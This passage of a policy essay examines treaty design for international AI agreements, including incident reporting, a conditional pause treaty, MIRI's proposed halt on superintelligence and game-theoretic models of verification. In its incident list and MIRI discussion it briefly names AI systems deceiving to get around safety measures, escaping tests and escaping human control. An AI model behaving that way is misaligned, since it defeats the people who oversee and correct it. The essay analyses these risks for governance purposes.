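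The result for one treaty shows how much findings can depend on method. In the pooled analysis, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including more child labour. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* compares countries that ratified the convention with weighted combinations of other countries. It notes that findings on human rights treaties have varied with the treaty and the method, and cites an analysis by Beth Simmons in which ratification slightly improved measles vaccination rates and had no significant effect on rates for another vaccine. Nearly every country has ratified this convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare members with.

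Researchers who divide their data in many ways can usually find some group with an impressive result. That is probably not how this study arrived at its comparisons by policy area and enforcement, because the team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed both.

The finding about enforcement is suggestive, and it agrees with Downs and colleagues' argument that deep treaties need penalties. But it doesn't show that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, according to Nautilus. Their members gain access to markets that outsiders lack, which gives them a reason to comply even without penalties. An AI treaty would have that advantage only if its members could withhold something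 valuable from states that stayed out.

### Whether depth costs members

Penalties are of little use if they deter states from joining a treaty. The best available test of whether they do is a statistical study by Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn, Vally Koubi and Gabriele Spilker. They counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006, and estimated how membership varied with the contents, allowing for how long each had been open.

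| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| Concerns a shared or global resource | −45% | Yes |

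Numerical targets multiply a treaty's expected membership by 0.70 and general assistance multiplies it by 1.80, so a treaty with both should have about 1.26 times as many members as one with neither. Bernauer and colleagues therefore conclude that governments don't have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

The opposing view has good examples. Downs and colleagues cite a Mediterranean plan whose sponsors won consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping. Pollution then increased. Susskind likewise argues in Issues in Science and Technology that financial penalties would lead even fewer countries to join environmental treaties.

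A model by the political scientist Michael Gilligan, which Bernauer and colleagues cite, partly reconciles the two sides. In the model, deeper commitments reduce membership only if every member has to adopt the same policy, so the trade-off disappears when states can take on different duties. The Montreal Protocol allowed for different duties by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply.

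However, these data record only whether a treaty has enforcement, not how strong it is. The Kyoto Protocol counts as having it because it provides for a body to oversee its goals. If most enforcement clauses are this weak, they would be unlikely to deter countries from joining. This finding and Hoffman's therefore don't together show that strong penalties work without reducing participation.

Reverse causation may also affect the estimate for assistance, since negotiators are most likely to offer poor countries money when they need them to join. The model is also far off for individual treaties. It predicts 64 ratifications for Kyoto, which has 109 in the data, and 56 for the convention on pollution from ships, which has 26. This may be partly because states follow one another. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* estimates that American ratification of the 1992 climate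 convention changed the chances that Russia, Mexico and others would ratify it or quite different treaties.

The more basic problem for AI is that the dataset counts every ratification equally. A treaty on frontier models with 150 members would count as having high participation even if neither the United States nor China had joined.

### Why the effect of alarm stays hidden

Neither of the two statistical studies measures how severe the warnings were. Adding such a measure would not be enough to isolate the effect of severe warnings on commitments, because severe warnings tend to concern problems that are hard to solve. Climate change is alarming partly because the whole economy depends on fossil fuels, which also makes it expensive to stop.

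Suppose there are 100 problems, half easy to solve and half hard, and a severe warning always raises the chance of a strong treaty by 10 percentage points.

| | Mild warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy problems** | 24 strong treaties from 40 problems (60%) | 7 from 10 (70%) |
| **Hard problems** | 1 from 10 (10%) | 8 from 40 (20%) |
| **All problems** | 25 from 50 (50%) | 15 from 50 (30%) |

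A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that alarm makes strong treaties less likely, although it helped in every case. If the severe warnings had mostly concerned easy problems instead, looking only at that row would make alarm seem far more useful than it is.

Both statistical studies cover only existing treaties, which distorts the picture further by leaving out failed negotiations, such as those for a forest treaty. Dimitrov calls the absence of a treaty a "non-regime" and has argued that scholars should study such cases as carefully as agreements. Bernauer and colleagues think their study probably underestimates how much specific obligations deter states from ratifying, since negotiators may have removed the most unpopular ones before states decided whether to ratify.

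This can also hide a benefit of alarm. Suppose frightening reports lead states to negotiate on 20 very hard problems, and the talks produce five weak treaties where there would otherwise have been none. A dataset of treaties would leave out the 15 failures and show the reports alongside five weak treaties, which lower the average depth.

Treaties may also lead to stronger science. Susskind observes that money for worldwide research often arrives only after states have adopted a first convention. When a researcher finds strong science alongside a strong treaty, the science may therefore be a result of the treaty rather than a cause of it.

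### A study that could isolate it

A better study would start from problems instead of treaties. Researchers could list every cross-border danger that scientists described in a given period, including those that never led to talks. They would record the cost of action and the conflicts of interest from documents written before the outcome. People who didn't know the outcome would grade the severity of each warning.

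Even this would leave two obstacles. First, no list of costs and conflicts captures everything that makes a problem hard. Second, there are too few problems to compare. A study would need about 350 problems with severe warnings and 350 similar ones without to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share that end in strong treaties.

Fisheries could overcome both obstacles, the first through random assignment and the second because catch decisions recur every year. Scientists could write two accurate summaries of the advice for each stock, with the same facts and recommended catch, but one would open with the risk of collapse and the other with the catch the stock could sustain. A lottery would decide which summary ministers received, and researchers would measure the percentage by which the ministers' limit exceeded the advice. Because the facts are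 identical, any average difference would come from the alarm rather than new information. Ministers would have to consent beforehand, and the lottery should assign the same type of summary to whole groups of stocks, since fright about cod might make the same minister more careful about haddock.

The results of a comparison across treaties would apply most directly to familiar dangers with an agreed unit of measurement, but AI is not a familiar danger and its risks have no agreed unit. Researchers could test the AI case more directly by giving officials from many countries differently worded summaries of the same AI risk assessment before a negotiation, then comparing the most demanding clause that each official recommended accepting. This would measure officials' advice to governments, which can differ from what governments sign.

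## Which designs for an AI agreement could states accept?

Researchers and officials have proposed AI agreements ranging from a shared rule for reporting accidents to a ban, possibly lasting decades, on training more capable models. Governments that distrust each other and disagree about the danger could accept the reporting rule, but it would not slow AI development. Only governments that were already very worried would sign the ban, which would slow development for everyone.

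### Reporting serious incidents within 72 hours

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents without publishing a definition of one. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that a common definition could cover:

- theft of a model's weights
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm
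- failure of safeguards against biological misuse
- deception that gets around safety measures
- behaviour outside a system's intended limits
- a significant loss of control

Companies would have about 72 hours to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a similar deadline, California requires reports of critical safety incidents, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting. Governments would mostly be aligning existing rules, which makes agreement easier but means that it would require little change.

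The definition and the deadline could still cause trouble. "Behaviour outside intended limits" might mean anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to a system escaping a test, so two countries could adopt the same definition and report very different things. A company may also take days to discover that its own system caused an incident, so honest companies could miss the deadline if the 72 hours begin with the incident. Starting the 72 hours only when the company is certain would benefit those that investigate slowly.

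Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, who led the safety discussions at the Geneva dialogue, also call for incident reporting, along with independent tests before release (*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay 2026). They want the UN to draw up a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the companies' Seoul pledges, and call this a "no regret" step.

Incident reporting carries some risk for states, because it can reveal secrets and other countries may punish honesty, as they did after South Africa reported the Omicron variant. States could reduce the risk of punishment by promising not to impose sanctions over incidents reported on time.

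The main benefit of reporting may come later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends it as groundwork for a treaty, because people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. Reports would give governments that evidence, but would not reduce the rivalry that makes governments unwilling to act on it.

### A treaty that halts development at a danger point

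Otto Barten first proposed a conditional treaty in a TIME essay in November 2024, noting that many people considered an immediate global pause politically unpalatable. The countries that signed, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came "too close to loss of control". The fuller version by Scholefield and colleagues works roughly like this:

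1. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, set a limit on the computation a developer may use in training before oversight begins.
2. Developers above the limit accept audits of their models, security and management. The institutes test each model during its development, with some access to its inner workings.
3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments make the developer pause.

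The audits would start at once, so only the duty to pause is conditional.

A conditional treaty, which requires a halt only if AI reaches a danger point, is a good answer to governments that want to wait for better evidence. Suppose a halt would cost a country $500 billion, and its government sees a 5 percent chance that AI will ever reach that point. The treaty then costs the country $25 billion on average, plus the audits. Governments that expect a halt can therefore sign the same treaty as sceptical governments that expect only the audits. In *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, supporters argue that this solves the "timing problem" of not knowing when dangerous AI will arrive.

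A duty to stop that begins only once a model can escape human control solves only part of the problem. Such a model is probably also very useful to the country that owns it, so the duty would begin just when stopping meant giving up the most. A sceptical government that signed because it expected to give up little might then reject the treaty rather than accept that the danger is real.

### Who would decide that AI had become too dangerous

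Barten chose the safety institutes because they know how to test models and are independent of the companies. He shared his essay on a forum under the name Otto, in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), and a reader objected that he had announced a solution but left its crucial details for the institutes to work out.

The objection is fair because testing is not yet adequate. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's results, and that the British institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A bad result is also hard to interpret. A model that can answer questions about biology isn't necessarily dangerous, although one that can't is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

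Barten suggested letting developers continue if they could show that the risk of losing control of AI was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, which he gave as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. The later paper cites an American target for reactor core damage of 0.01 percent a year, five times as high. Engineers can estimate such figures for reactors from decades of operation, but nobody has comparable data for AI.

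States would also dispute who should do the testing. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so China and the United States would have to trust each other's tests of their own models. The leading country would be tempted to find its own models safe, and countries behind it would be tempted to find them dangerous. In 2025 China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

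Scholefield and colleagues don't say what happens if the institutes disagree. Suppose that two honest institutes each have a 70 percent chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe one to be dangerous, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for a pause | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either institute can order it | 91% | 19% |
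| Both must agree | 49% | 1% |

The first rule would let one rival stop the other's best model, and the second would give each a veto, as a consensus rule does. Even a judge both sides accept may not be enough, since EU ministers often overrode their scientific advisers on fisheries.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a much stricter agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They consider this the only acceptable way to deal with the risk that such an AI would escape control and cause human extinction.

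| Training run, in computing operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No restrictions |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit on computation is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much as the limit would allow.

A limit on computation alone would soon become too loose, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, after about two years, a developer could match a model trained with ten times the limit while staying within it. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify.

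Verification depends on tracking chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Members would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at half capacity all 16 would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one.

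Inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Research is harder to detect, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods.

Countries that stayed out of the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. These measures deal with free riding more thoroughly than the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did, but they could work only against weaker countries, because nobody could safely force the United States or China to stop. Those two countries would be the first members of the executive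 council that runs the agreement, so a small state could not block a decision.

### Objections to the halt

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign an agreement, but they argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be reason enough. In a survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10 percent, and a leader could understand Scher and colleagues' arguments and still not share their conclusion.

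Their more practical reply is that states could begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add limits as concern grew. But they also warn against delaying the halt itself, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training. By then, more chips will also have spread to more places.

Critics also worry that a government could misuse inspectors' tracking of chips and researchers to surveil its own citizens. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave it under the control of one to ten people. They add that narrow legal powers and multilateral oversight would limit abuse. This answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would see little to justify so much surveillance. Scher and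 colleagues also don't address the power that the United States and China would have over everyone else's access to chips, which countries that already resent the concentration of AI would surely notice.

The halt would also sacrifice benefits. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models and encourage specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, and members could get access to computing facilities for permitted uses. They admit that the world would still lose any benefits of more capable general models and that the United States would give up its lead, but they think the risk justifies these losses. A government that expects large medical or economic gains from such models and considers extinction very unlikely would disagree, and the draft offers it no compensation.

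### When the limits should end

A government will hesitate to accept limits if it can't see how they would end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under control and experts agree that their methods work. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents among treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None listed conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early.

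Finke assumes a limit on training computation like MIRI's, signed by the NATO countries and China, with the United States about seven months ahead. He also assumes that governments fear AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that the main penalty for cheating is a bad reputation. An expert council could decide when to relax the limit, but governments might reject its judgment for the same reasons they might reject the judgment of the safety institutes. One government may care most about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and either may be willing to take more risk than the council.

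He therefore recommends limits for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions for safe development afterwards. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies might spend the final months preparing to race again.

Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider began to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The short notice makes joining safer but weakens the agreement, because each member can rely on the others' restraint for only four months at a time.

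### Why restraint becomes harder to verify

A pause may become harder to sustain even if both countries want it to last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later a secret programme starts during the pause, the faster it progresses.

The follower begins six months behind. At first it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, because it can no longer learn as much from the leader's new discoveries. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.74 months, although the visible gap hasn't changed. To respond in time, the leader has to discover the cheating before the follower catches up.

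Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and the other responds too late. If the other responds in time, they race and the cheat gets 1.0. The probability of catching a secret programme in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

where m is the average number of discoveries per month that the monitoring would produce and w is the number of months available. Compliance is at least as good as cheating if this probability is 32 percent or more. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and a country will pay no more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

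| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

At the original monitoring cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. It lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but cannot start if monitoring costs twice as much. If the follower must also match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes less risky and lasts until month 25.5. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

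These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost without data and took the 12-month catch-up time from another group's scenario. He also assumes that briefly falling behind is a serious loss, although in his own model the original leader would still reach the most advanced AI first. His finding that the time to respond shrinks depends less on these choices than the dates do. It does depend on computing power continuing to grow, so states could stop the shrinking by freezing the number of chips. That would add to the cost, since the same chips also serve ordinary customers.

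The model may also make verification look too easy. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a country that weighs its average payoff, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring to reduce that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspections might expose, which may worry both governments more than the expense.

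### How the designs compare

| Design | Cost to the leading state | What states must check | If the US or China stays out | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low; some loss of secrecy | Whether companies report honestly and on time | Still useful, but misses many of the most serious incidents | Accident reporting in aviation and nuclear power |
| Conditional treaty | Audits now, perhaps a halt later | Large training runs and how dangerous the models are | A halt would let the absent country pull ahead | EU catch limits based on scientific advice |
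| MIRI's halt | Its lead and future general models, perhaps for decades | Chips, their use and research | If the US stopped alone, China might catch up in about six months | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Fixed-term limits | Similar to a halt, but for a known period | Training runs, then the conditions for relaxing the limit | Members would probably withdraw | The Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term |

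Governments could accept incident reporting now, since it would add little to what some of them already require at home. A conditional treaty is plausible if the United States and China can agree on who would judge whether its conditions had been met, though complying might be harder for them than signing. Either form of strong limit would require both governments to become much more worried than they are now, and each to know that the other was.

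The easier designs delay strict limits, and by the time those limits apply, more chips will exist and cheating may be harder to detect. States could partly make up for this by recording where large numbers of chips are before they agree on any limit. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could already require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. These records would not stop anyone from training a model, but each government could start keeping its own without waiting for a treaty. Rivals would still need some way to check the records, but inspectors would have some information to start from.
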